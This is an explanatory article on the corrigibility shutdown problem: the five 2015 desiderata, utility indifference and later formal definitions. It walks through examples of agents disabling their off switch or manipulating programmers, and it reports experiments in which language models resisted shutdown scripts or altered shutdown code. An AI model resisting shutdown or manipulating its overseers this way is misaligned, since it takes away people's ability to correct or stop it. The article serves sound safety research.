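# The 2015 shutdown-problem desiderata and their ambiguities

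## The shutdown problem and the five desiderata of 2015

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its off button, takes no steps to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its ordinary work. It is part of the study of corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction from the people who built it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) presents a small mathematical model of the problem and five desiderata, the requirements that a solution has to meet.

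Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The fourth author, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a January 2015 workshop in Austin, but MIRI's *New paper* (2014) had announced it the previous October, so both 2014 and 2015 appear in the literature as its date.

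Designers still measure their work against the 2015 list. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method said to satisfy the first three requirements and the fifth, with an extension for the fourth. Nayebi claims to satisfy all five in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a January 2026 workshop paper. Judging such claims requires knowing what the five requirements mean, which depends heavily on their wording.

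### Why almost any goal gives a reason to avoid shutdown

The agents in the 2015 paper are expected-utility maximizers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given the act, and the agent picks the act with the highest average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. The choice depends on the sizes of the numbers as well as their order. If the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead,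 their ranking stays the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker leaves it.

An agent can fit this definition and resist shutdown without being selfish. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips its factory makes in a day, which is 100 if it runs all day and 40 if the programmers stop it at noon. The agent believes there is a 50% chance that they will stop it. If it simply works, it expects 70 paperclips. If it first disables the off switch, it loses enough time to make 10 fewer paperclips but expects 90, so it disables the switch. *Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, gives the same explanation for agents that make smiles or paperclips. They resist because they would make fewer if stopped, not because they have a separate goal of survival. According to Yudkowsky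 (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, even the goal of bringing someone coffee is enough to make an agent resist shutdown.

Writing a shutdown routine into the code works for a simple program. But an agent that can rewrite itself, and can work out how the routine affects its paperclip count, has a reason to delete it. Learning that its programmers meant to give it some other goal does not help, because the agent judges a proposed change of goal by the goal it has now.

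Soares and colleagues also reject two quick repairs. The first is to make the agent uncertain about its utility function. They imagine an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction but unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this better. It has a reason to find out which, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging. The second repair is to penalize the agent for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. The agent still has its original reason to do these things, so it has a reason to look for ways of doing them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover.

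Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes the step from self-preservation being useful for most goals to agents resisting shutdown. He points out that self-preservation can serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, since the agent may also care about human preferences or well-being. Predicting resistance therefore requires assumptions about what the agent's goals are and how much each weighs. This is a fair objection to a forecast about the systems that companies will build. It does less damage to the 2015 problem, which was to specify a utility function that gives the right weight to accepting shutdown. The attempts in the 2015 paper to do so failed.

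Thorstad also reviews a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all released in 2025) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 2% in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A Google DeepMind team then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them how to comply. These experiments measure behaviour under particular prompts. They cannot establish whether a model meets the 2015 desiderata, because those concern a utility function and nobody has written one down for these models.

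### The three-step model

The agent in the paper acts twice. It first picks an action a1 from a finite set A1. The programmers then press the button or leave it alone, and the agent makes an observation o from a finite set O. The observations from which the agent learns that its button has been pressed form the subset Press. Finally, the agent picks an action a2 from a finite set A2, which includes some actions that count as shutting down. The utility function U(a1, o, a2) scores the whole sequence.

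The agent works backwards. For every first action and observation it finds the second action with the highest U, written A2(a1, o). It then scores each first action by

E[U ; a1] = Σ p(o ; a1) · U(a1, o, A2(a1, o)), summed over all o in O,

and takes the one with the highest score. The term p(o ; a1) is the probability of observing o if the agent takes a1. Hiding the button, reassuring the programmers and frightening them into a press are all first actions, and what they have in common is that they shift probability into Press or out of it.

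In this model, a button press only gives the agent information, and the agent may then choose to shut down. The paperclip agent would keep making paperclips after observing a press, so all of the shutdown behaviour has to come from U.

The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, is their first attempt to state what they want. The paper calls it potentially flawed and "untrusted", which is why there is a button. The other, U_S, rewards shutting down. The paper takes U_S as given, although it acknowledges that this is unrealistic and that defining safe shutdown is itself a hard problem. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one function U, such that a U-agent (an agent that maximizes expected U) behaves corrigibly towards its button.

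The obvious way to combine the two utility functions is to use U_N when the button is not pressed and U_S when it is. If U_S gives 40 points for shutting down after a press and none for carrying on, the paperclip agent shuts down when the button is pressed. But it still expects 70 points from working and 90 from disabling the button first, so it disables the button. If the reward for shutting down is raised to 200, working has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 200 = 150, while scaring the programmers into a certain press gives 200. Multiplying U_S by five therefore turns an agent that blocks its button into one that seeks the press, even though U_S still ranks outcomes in the same order. The paper's main proposal, utility indifference, adds a correction term to U_S to remove both incentives.

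### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues number their requirements. Kept close to the original, with its verbs, they are:

1. U must incentivize shutdown if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. U must not incentivize the agent to prevent a press of the button.
3. U must not incentivize the agent to press its own button, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U must incentivize U-agents to build subagents and successors only insofar as these also obey shutdown commands.
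5. Otherwise, a U-agent should maximize U_N.

A subagent is a system that the agent builds or controls, such as the software for a fleet of construction machines. A successor is a later version of the agent, or its replacement.

The first four desiderata are requirements on what U rewards. Only the fifth is directly about what the agent does. The requirements use the word "incentivize" because *Corrigibility* treats it as unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators and merely lacks the means. Such a system never prevents a press, but it is still the kind of system the paper aims to avoid. Conversely, an agent may prevent a press although U gave it no incentive to do so, for example by parking a delivery truck across the control-room door for reasons unrelated to the button.

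"Only insofar as" places a condition on building other systems. Taken literally, it does not require the agent to build any, or to add shutdown behaviour to machines that others have made. "Otherwise" gives the first four requirements some kind of precedence over U_N but does not specify how much of U_N the agent may give up to satisfy them.

Later restatements often change these words. Nayebi presents the five as the definition of corrigibility. The headings of the second and third items keep the word "incentives", but the text under the second is a rule about conduct: the agent "must not stop humans" from pressing the button. Nayebi also calls U_N the "intended" utility function, whereas the 2015 authors treated it as a first draft they did not trust. The one-sentence summary in *Corrigibility Transformation* omits "incentivize" and lists not preventing the press, not causing it, and ensuring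 corrigibility in any new agents. A design can pass under one wording and fail under another, so an evaluator has to choose a wording before checking the proof.

In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares et al. wrote that they were "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails" and that a solution must meet "at least the following" desiderata, which they called "intuitive". Failing one of the five therefore counts against a design, but meeting all five would not show that it is corrigible in general. They knew of no utility function that met them all, and they did not expect anyone to fit real machines with shutdown buttons on this plan. They chose shutdown, a crude form of correction, because it makes a small, formal model for studying the rest. MIRI researchers later compared such utility functions to textbook physics exercises and partly regretted the "shutdown" framing. They did so in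 *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The broader description of corrigibility

The same paper contains an earlier, looser list of four conditions, which readers sometimes mistake for the five desiderata. A corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

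The two lists overlap on tolerating shutdown and on new agents, but differ elsewhere. Suppose an agent notices that the wire to its button has come loose. The four-part description calls for a repair or a report. None of the five desiderata clearly does, since the agent did not cut the wire and U need not reward leaving it loose. The five also contain no general ban on deception. The four-part description does not forbid an agent from pressing its own button or require it to do its job well.

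Thorstad gives the four-part description as the original framing of the shutdown problem, then narrows it by dropping the ban on causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. The 2015 paper addresses a different case, in which an agent does harm on purpose to get its button pressed. A requirement could in principle allow the first behavior and forbid the second, but Desideratum 3 as written makes no exception for good motives.

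The repair desideratum is also disputed. Arbital's *Corrigibility* treats rebuilding a destroyed shutdown button as a stronger, optional form of corrigibility, because programmers may prefer an agent that stays passive about its own shutdown to one that helps with it.

### Conditioning and intervening

Before testing the desiderata with numbers, we need one more distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the example of a barometer, whose low readings accompany storms because low air pressure causes both. Suppose that pressure is low on 20 days out of 100, that the barometer reads low on exactly those days, and that storms occur on 15 of them and on no other days. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm with probability 15/20, or 0.75. This is called conditioning, which here means considering only the days with a low reading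 and calculating the fraction that have storms.

If someone picks a day at random and pushes the needle to "low" by hand, the chance of a storm is 15/100, or 0.15, as on any other day, because the needle has no effect on the weather. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the other causal relations unchanged. The usual notation is do(low).

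Like the needle, the button provides evidence. If programmers tend to press it when something has gone wrong, an unpressed button suggests that things have gone well. An agent that conditions on no press computes expected utility only over the cases in which the button is not pressed, and good outcomes are over-represented among them. An agent that uses do(no press) computes expected utility as if someone had prevented the press from outside, whatever the programmers had seen, so good and bad outcomes keep their ordinary proportions. Utility indifference, as Soares and colleagues formulated it, uses conditioning. They suspected that some form of counterfactual reasoning might work better and left the question to future work.

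## Which desiderata were stated in mathematics and which in words

Soares and colleagues wrote all five desiderata in English. Their mathematics consists of the three-step model and six theorems about how an agent behaves in it under particular choices of U. No theorem uses a general definition of "prevent", "cause", "subagent" or "otherwise". A proof that some U satisfies a theorem's formula therefore does not by itself show that U meets a desideratum, because an evaluator also has to judge how well the formula matches the English.

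One word in the list, "incentivize", has a formal sense. In the theorems, U incentivizes action a over action b if E[U; a] > E[U; b], meaning the agent expects more utility from a. This definition compares two particular actions, whereas Desiderata 2 and 3 concern preventing and causing a button press in general. Turning them into formulas would also require specifying which actions count as preventing or causing a press, and what to compare each of them with.

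### The utility-indifference formula

Theorems 1 and 2 concern the simple mixture of U_N and U_S that led the paperclip agent either to block its button or to seek a press. The other four theorems concern utility indifference, a method the paper adapts from earlier work by Armstrong. It defines U as

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o is not in Press,

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o is in Press,

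where the correction term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

The vertical bar means "given", so the first expectation is conditional on no press and the second on a press.

Suppose that a first action has an expected U_N of 10 without a press and an expected U_S of 3 with one. Then f = 10 − 3 = 7, and the press case is worth 3 + 7 = 10. If the chance of a press is p, the action as a whole is worth

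(1 − p) × 10 + p × (3 + 7) = 10,

whatever the value of p. Without the correction, the same action would be worth 9.3 at a 10% chance of a press and 3.7 at a 90% chance, so the agent would give up some production to keep the chance low.

Soares and colleagues describe the two parts of f as a bonus and a penalty. The bonus of 10 makes up for the utility the agent loses by shutting down, so it has no reason to prevent a press. With the bonus alone, however, a press would be worth 13, and the agent would try to cause one. The penalty of 3 removes that incentive.

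The correction has to be worked out separately for each first action. If a better production plan is worth 12 without a press and 1 with one, its correction is 11. Using 7 for this plan too would make a press worth only 8, and the agent would again want to avoid it. The correction also has to change over time, because an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery has more to lose from shutdown than before. In a model with many steps, f must therefore include a bonus and a penalty for every partial history of actions and observations.

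Calculating f(a1) requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. This is not circular, because f(a1) does not depend on the second action, so adding it to U_S does not change which second action is best. Suppose that after a press U_S gives 3 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on. Adding 7 to both makes them 10 and 7, so shutting down still scores higher, as it would with any other value of f. One can therefore find the best second action from U_S alone after a press and from U_N alone otherwise, use those choices to calculate the two expectations, and subtract to get f.

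*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a gap in the formula. Calculating an average given no press involves dividing by the probability of no press. If the agent is certain that a press will follow a1, that probability is zero and f(a1) is undefined. Holtman encountered this problem when he simulated an agent that runs a car factory and foresees exactly when people will press its button. He had the simulator replace the undefined term with zero, and the agent diverted production capacity into lobbying for a later press. He argues that no other constant would have restored the balance either. The gap matters for Desideratum 3 because the most obvious way to violate it is for the agent to press its own button with certainty, and the formula assigns no value to that action.

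### Theorems 3, 4 and 5

Theorem 3 states that a U-agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as a U_S-agent would. This follows because f adds the same amount to each possible second action.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Write v_N(a1) for E[U_N | no press; a1], the value of a first action in the cases without a press. The theorem states that if v_N(a) > v_N(b), then U incentivizes a over b. To prove it, let p be the probability of a press after a1, and assume that it is neither 0 nor 1. Without a press, U is the same as U_N, so

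E[U | no press; a1] = v_N(a1).

With a press, the two U_S terms cancel:

E[U | press; a1] = E[U_S | press; a1] + v_N(a1) − E[U_S | press; a1] = v_N(a1).

Averaging the two cases gives

E[U; a1] = (1 − p) · v_N(a1) + p · v_N(a1) = v_N(a1).

The agent therefore ranks its first actions by v_N alone. It will not accept even a slightly lower v_N to make a press more or less likely.

By Theorem 5, a U-agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N-agent would if it believed that nobody will press the button. If the U-agent then observes no press, it also chooses its second action as a U_N-agent would.

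Although p has dropped out of the calculation, the button can still affect the agent's choice. The average v_N covers only the cases without a press, and the agent may be able to influence which cases those are, for example by arranging for a press whenever it loses a coin toss.

### How the formulas compare with the English

To study manipulation, Soares and colleagues describe one kind of action that prevents a press. Such an action has a lower v_N and a lower probability of a press than some default action. They warn that this is not "a necessary or sufficient description" of manipulative actions.

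Suppose the default action is worth 100 and carries a 50% chance of a press, while an alternative is worth 95 and carries a 10% chance. The alternative could be jamming the button, or it could be spending extra effort to make sure that a new subagent is corrigible, which reassures the programmers and makes them less likely to press. Both fit the description, but only jamming the button is manipulative, so the description is not sufficient. It is also not necessary, because the paper counts the scheme with the coin as a violation of Desideratum 3, even though that scheme raises v_N instead of lowering it and so falls outside the description.

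Theorem 4 rules out every incentive of the kind described, in both directions. Even so, Soares and colleagues conclude that utility indifference fails Desiderata 2 and 3. They say it meets Desideratum 5 "for an appropriate interpretation" of the words, but in an undesirable way. The table lists their verdicts.

| Desideratum | Nearest formal statement | Met, according to the 2015 paper? | What stays undefined |
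|---|---|---|---|
| 1. U must incentivize shutdown after a press | Theorem 3: after a press, the agent chooses as a U_S-agent would | Yes | U_S, and what counts as shutting down |
| 2. U must not incentivize preventing a press | Theorem 4: the agent accepts no loss of v_N to make a press less likely | No | Which actions count as preventing a press, and the default to compare them with |
| 3. U must not incentivize causing a press | Theorem 4: the agent accepts no loss of v_N to make a press more likely | No | Which actions count as causing a press, and the default to compare them with |
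| 4. U must incentivize building subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands | No formula for success; Theorem 6 describes a failure | No | What counts as a subagent or as obedience, and how much the agent should pay for it |
| 5. Otherwise, a U-agent should maximize U_N | Theorem 5: the agent acts like a U_N-agent that believes nobody will press | Yes, on one interpretation | What "otherwise" covers, and which beliefs about the button the agent should use |

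Desideratum 4 is the furthest from a formula, because the model does not represent subagents. Building one is simply a first action. The paper assumes that U_S gives a low score to any first action that leaves the agent unable to shut down fully, and Theorem 6 shows that a U-agent ignores this score when choosing its first action.

Soares and colleagues considered the translation into mathematics unfinished. They noticed a tension between Desiderata 4 and 5 and wrote that it called into question "how these intuitive desiderata might be formalized". They asked what it should mean to preserve shutdown behaviour but maximize U_N "otherwise", and how much time and effort the agent should spend on preserving that behaviour.

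The choice of formula can determine whether a solution is possible. If an evaluator defines Desideratum 5 by Theorem 5, that definition fixes the agent's first action, except where two actions tie. Any other U that met the definition would lead to the same choices, including the scheme with the coin, so no U could satisfy both Desideratum 3 and Desideratum 5 in every situation. This argument does not apply under a different definition of "otherwise", and someone would then have to work out whether the two desiderata are compatible.

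### Did the paper translate most of the list?

Holtman designed an agent that he says satisfies all five desiderata, but he gives formulas for only the first and the fifth. His version of Desideratum 1 requires that, in every state after the shutdown button is pressed, the agent choose the same action as an agent that has only the shutdown reward. His version of Desideratum 5 requires that, in every state before a press, it choose the same action as an agent that has only the normal reward plus a penalty for losing the means to carry out a shutdown.

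For Desiderata 2 and 3, Holtman relies on engineering measures that put the agent at a disadvantage if it presses or disables its button. His simulations show why these measures are needed. The agent leaves the button alone when pressing or disabling it lowers car production in that time step by 1%, but presses or disables it when doing so raises production by 1%.

His case for Desideratum 4 is partly formal. He proves, under certain assumptions, that the agent has an incentive to protect the shutdown part of its own reward function, which is relevant to successors. He also expects advanced agents to prefer subagents they can stop when those subagents work on only part of a task, but he does not prove this.

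In 2021 he wrote that the 2015 paper had mapped most of the desiderata to equivalent mathematical statements, so that a designer might prove that an agent meets them. The table shows that every desideratum has a theorem that bears on it, but most have no equivalent theorem. Theorem 3 comes close to Desideratum 1, given a satisfactory U_S. Theorem 5 captures one interpretation of Desideratum 5. Theorem 4 cannot be equivalent to Desiderata 2 and 3, because utility indifference satisfies the theorem but, according to the paper, violates both desiderata. Desideratum 4 has no formula that a successful design could satisfy.

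The two proofs of Desideratum 5 establish different things. In the 2015 paper, the U-agent matches an agent that believes no button press will come, while in Holtman's paper, the agent matches one that may fully expect a press but whose reward function stays the same afterwards. To interpret a claim that a design "provably meets Desideratum 5", a reader therefore needs to know which agent the proof uses for comparison.

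### Requirements on U and requirements on conduct

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call the 2015 list "formal desiderata" and observe that it is "phrased in terms of incentives". "Formal" fits the setting, since the list appears alongside the model, but the items are English sentences. "Phrased in terms of incentives" is accurate for the first four items and points to a further ambiguity.

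Suppose an agent takes the cable from its shutdown button to mend a conveyor belt. This raises v_N from 100 to 105, and the agent would have taken a doorbell cable just as readily. If Desideratum 2 is a rule of conduct that forbids preventing a press, the agent has broken it. If it is a requirement on U, whether U meets it depends on what "incentivize" means. In the sense used in the theorems, U incentivizes taking the cable over leaving it, and taking it prevents a press. In the everyday sense, U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press, because all the gain comes from mending the belt. The 2015 paper leaves both interpretations open.

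Later papers have supplied definitions that decide such cases. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an "instrumental control incentive", which exists when an agent can influence its utility through a particular variable. The test keeps the agent's decision fixed but gives the variable the value it would have had under another decision. If the earlier action, worth 10 without a press and 3 with one, carries a 50% chance of a press, the agent expects 6.5 without the correction term. If only the press changes, to what it would have been had the agent blocked the button, and its chance falls to 10%, the expected value rises to 9.3, so the agent has an incentive to control the press. With f = 7, both values are 10 and the incentive disappears. Mending the belt does not count as such an incentive, because its benefit does not pass through the button.

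*Corrigibility Transformation* instead compares the agent's best actions in two versions of its environment. In the second version, updates sent through the official channels leave the agent's goal unchanged. A goal is corrigible if the set of best actions is always the same in both. In the paper's example, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. If it cannot refuse requests, its best plan is to detour to a button that disables them. It has no reason to detour in the second version, where requests cannot change its goal, so the goal is not corrigible. The agent that takes the cable passes this test as long as mending the belt is the best action in both versions.

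This definition covers only the avoidance of updates. The paper has another formula for goals that lead an agent to seek changes to itself, so it treats the concerns behind Desiderata 2 and 3 separately, while the 2015 paper has a single theorem for both. It also defines a "recursively corrigible" goal, which gives the agent reason to create only agents with goals of the same kind. But it initially takes as given which actions would create the wrong kind of agent, and that is much of what Desideratum 4 leaves undefined.

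Other definitions concern what happens to the button, whatever the agent's reasons. Nayebi measures how much the agent's action changes the expected working order of the off switch, compared with doing nothing. Taking the cable changes it a great deal, so the agent fails.

Carey and Everitt deliberately define their own standard in terms of behaviour. One of its conditions is obedience, written as

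P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Here H = 0 is a human request to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system and any subagents have shut down. The formula requires the system to shut down with certainty if someone sets the request from outside. An agent fails if its button is disconnected and the request can no longer reach it. Carey and Everitt point out that a behavioural standard is easier to test, because the evaluator need not look inside the agent or assume that it maximizes a utility function. But obedience alone does not stop an agent from talking people out of making the request. They therefore also require the human to request shutdown whenever it is needed, and shutdown to do no net harm. As a result, the same agent can meet the standard with one overseer and fail it with another.

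A third kind of wording concerns the agent's intentions. Thorstad quotes a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which the agent must not "try" to prevent or cause a press. The agent that took the cable was trying to mend a belt, so it would probably satisfy this rule. Carey and Everitt note that formalizing such a rule directly would probably require a formal account of intent. Thornley's version also has no separate requirement for subagents and successors, and it requires the agent to pursue its goals "competently" instead of maximizing U_N. A design could therefore satisfy it and still fail Desiderata 4 and 5.

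## Does the agent shut down when the button is pressed?

Desideratum 1 looks like the easiest of the five to check, but evaluators can interpret it differently depending on what counts as a press, what counts as shutting down, and whether the agent must still shut down when other parts of its design contain mistakes. Soares and colleagues conclude that an agent under utility indifference passes, because it acts as a U_S-agent would after observing a press. Whether an evaluator should agree depends on how those three questions are answered.

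### What counts as a press

In ordinary English a button press is a physical event, but in the 2015 model it is an observation, so physically pressing the button matters only if it changes what the agent observes. Both differ from what the programmers care about, which is that the agent stops when they want it to.

The button can be pressed without the agent observing it if equipment fails. Suppose the wire from the button fails to carry the signal for 1 press in 50. An agent that shuts down whenever it observes a press satisfies Theorem 3, yet it keeps working after 2% of actual presses. The agent can't distinguish a lost signal from an ordinary day, so changing U would help only if it made the agent shut down on ordinary days too. An evaluator who takes "pressed" to mean a physical press must therefore inspect the wiring as well as U.

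A designer could instead define U by the physical button and let the agent estimate whether someone has pressed it. Carey and Everitt point out that an indifferent agent then maximizes a mixture of U_N and U_S, weighted by its beliefs. Suppose carrying on is worth 100 under U_N and 0 under U_S, while shutting down is worth 0 under U_N and 40 under U_S. If the agent assigns probability q to a press, it shuts down only if 40q > 100(1 − q), which requires q to be above about 0.71, so an agent that is 70% sure of a press carries on. The correction term doesn't change this choice, because it adds the same amount to both options.

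Desideratum 3 covers whether the agent should press its own button. If the agent does press it, Desideratum 1 requires it to shut down if a press is an observation or a physical event. If a press means a request from the programmers, they haven't made one, so the agent may carry on.

If only real requests count, the agent has to decide which requests are real. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) hid fake emergency-halt messages in files and query results that language models read while working. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Anthropic's Fable 5 in one. Fable 5 did better if a press has to come from the operator, but Gemini did better if any message the model sees counts as a press. On the same kind of task, Fable 5 also failed to comply with 23% of genuine requests when it had no way to authenticate them, and with none when it had a tool for checking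 the sender's signature.

The definition of a press also determines whether a behavior violates Desideratum 1 or Desideratum 2. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room and could see a shutdown button through the dog's camera. A press took effect on the dog's next action. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, for example by changing the shutdown code. In those trials, the model violated Desideratum 1 by failing to shut down after a press. It did not violate Desideratum 2, which concerns preventing a press, because the person had already pressed the button.

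### What counts as shutting down

Soares and colleagues first define shutdown with a predicate Sh, which marks some of the agent's possible second actions as shutdowns. U_S scores those actions high and the rest low. An evaluator only has to look at which action the agent takes after a press. Later in the paper they allow any U_S that rewards shutdown, including one that also scores the first action, because switching off the original hardware is not enough if the agent has already built a machine that nobody can stop. Shutting down then means choosing whichever second action scores highest under U_S.

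An agent can pass this test without fully stopping. Suppose it has left itself unable to stop one of its cranes. U_S gives 40 for stopping everything, 5 for switching off the main computer while the crane keeps running, and 0 for carrying on as before. After a press, the agent switches off the computer and gets 5, the highest score it can still get. It passes the test because it has acted exactly as a U_S-agent would, but it fails Carey and Everitt's obedience condition, which counts a system as shut down only if its subagents have stopped too.

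The larger difficulty is deciding what U_S should reward. An agent that runs on one computer and has had little effect on the world can save its state to disk and turn off the power. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it is halfway through constructing a building. Suppose one of its cranes is holding a steel beam above the site. The agent could cut the power, spend 20 minutes lowering the beam first, or spend three days taking down everything it has built. If U_S rewards speed, the agent will cut the power, which endangers anyone below. If U_S penalizes injuries, it will lower the beam first. If U_S rewards restoring the site, it will demolish the building, which leaves parts of the agent running for three days after people have stopped trusting it. All three versions satisfy Theorem 3, because in each case the agent does what its U_S rewards.

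Adding more conditions to U_S can create new problems. Soares and colleagues warn that any policy requiring the agent to dispose of dangerous materials is open to "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for satisfying a goal as literally stated while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent told to leave no hazards behind might finish a building because its half-finished frame is dangerous.

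Allowing the agent time to shut down creates a similar problem. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) defines shutdown as reaching a state that the agent cannot leave, possibly after a delay. The paper acknowledges that an agent can meet this definition even if it resists for a time or improperly influences the decision to shut it down. An agent that finished the building and then switched itself off would also meet the definition.

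One way to simplify U_S is to give the clean-up to someone else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes halting an agent from reversing its effects, and makes whoever controls the agent's execution environment responsible for the reversal. The building agent could then leave the frame to people, but it would still have to deal with the beam. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) objects that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is. Of the forty AI governance instruments it surveys, seven contain binding stopping requirements, and none fully explains what a stop must preserve or when operation may resume.

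Shutting down an AI system is also becoming less like unplugging a single computer. Powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Carey and Everitt add that switching off a system may be dangerous if it runs an electricity network, and may achieve little if it has outsourced its work. Ideally, they write, the agent would stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. These aims can conflict, because handing over an electricity network safely requires the agent to keep influencing it for a while.

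Even if shutdown is satisfactorily defined, the reward for it must outweigh the value of the agent's task if the task still counts after a press. In the 2015 design the task no longer counts, so U_S only has to rank shutting down first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a model that adds the value of the task to the value of following the shutdown instruction. If obeying is worth 40 and finishing the task is worth 100, the agent finishes the task. A sufficiently valuable task would outweigh any finite reward for obeying, so the paper gives the instruction lexical priority, meaning that the agent compares its options on obedience first and uses the task only to break ties.

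### Errors in the rest of the design

Under utility indifference, U_N has no influence on what the agent does after a press, so errors in U_N don't prevent shutdown. But shutdown does depend on U_S being right. If a programmer reverses a sign, so that shutting down scores −40 instead of 40 while carrying on still scores 0, the agent carries on.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) argued that an agent should still shut down despite errors of this kind. The paper examined agents that learn what a person wants from that person's instructions, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Earlier theorems had shown that such an agent has reason to follow a shutdown instruction, because the instruction is evidence about what the person wants. But the theorems assumed that the agent interprets this evidence correctly.

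In Carey's example, the person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and which only the person knows. The agent can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent values the risky route at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54, and takes it whatever the person tells it. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, which contribute 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the person's average outcome. The other 95% contribute at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever instructions they give.

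Adding a shutdown option partway along the risky route does not help, because the faulty agent expects 2 or 54 from continuing and ignores the instruction to stop. Carey then hard-coded the agent to obey it. The person can now tell the agent to take the safe route and, if it takes the risky one anyway, tell it to shut down. This yields 1 when the agent works properly and 0 when it is faulty, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

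The hard-coded agent reliably shuts down when told to, but it does not meet Desideratum 1 as worded in the 2015 paper, because its reward function gives it no incentive to shut down. Separate code overrides its choice. Carey's next game adds a path around the point where the person can stop the agent. With no incentive to shut down, the faulty agent takes that path, and the person again loses on average.

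Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on a small module, simple enough for people to verify, that can override everything else. Even if the agent's rewards, initial beliefs or list of possible actions are wrong, it should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought it feasible to describe such an agent within CIRL but did not construct one.

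An evaluator who assumes the design has no errors could therefore pass a value-learning agent that would fail Carey's standard. No design can survive every error, because some part of it has to carry out the shutdown. A useful proof of Desideratum 1 would list the parts that must work correctly. For utility indifference, these include the button's sensor, U_S and the code that selects the second action.

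### Conditions on behaviour instead of incentives

Carey and Everitt call their behavioural standard "shutdown instructability". Write V for the human's own utility, with 0 as a neutral outcome, and V(S = 0) for what that utility would be if the system shut down. The standard has three conditions:

- **Obedience:** as described earlier, a request to shut down (H = 0) always leads the system and its subagents to shut down (S = 0).
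- **Vigilance:** if E[V | what the human observes] < E[V(S = 0) | what the human observes], then H = 0. The human requests shutdown whenever continuing is worse than stopping, and the agent's behaviour must ensure this with probability 1.
- **Caution:** E[V(S = 0)] ≥ 0. Shutting down does no harm on average.

Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. Suppose a conversation is worth 4 to the user on half of all days and −6 on the other half, and closing it is worth 0. If the user can tell the days apart and the chatbot obeys, the user gets 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 on average. If the chatbot persuades the user never to close it, the average is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. In general, an agent that meets all three conditions cannot leave the human worse off than neutral on average, because the human asks it to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, it obeys, and caution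 ensures that stopping is worth at least 0.

Caution is necessary because an agent could otherwise make itself indispensable. If letting the agent continue does the human 20 units of harm but shutting it down abruptly would do 100, a vigilant human has no reason to request a shutdown.

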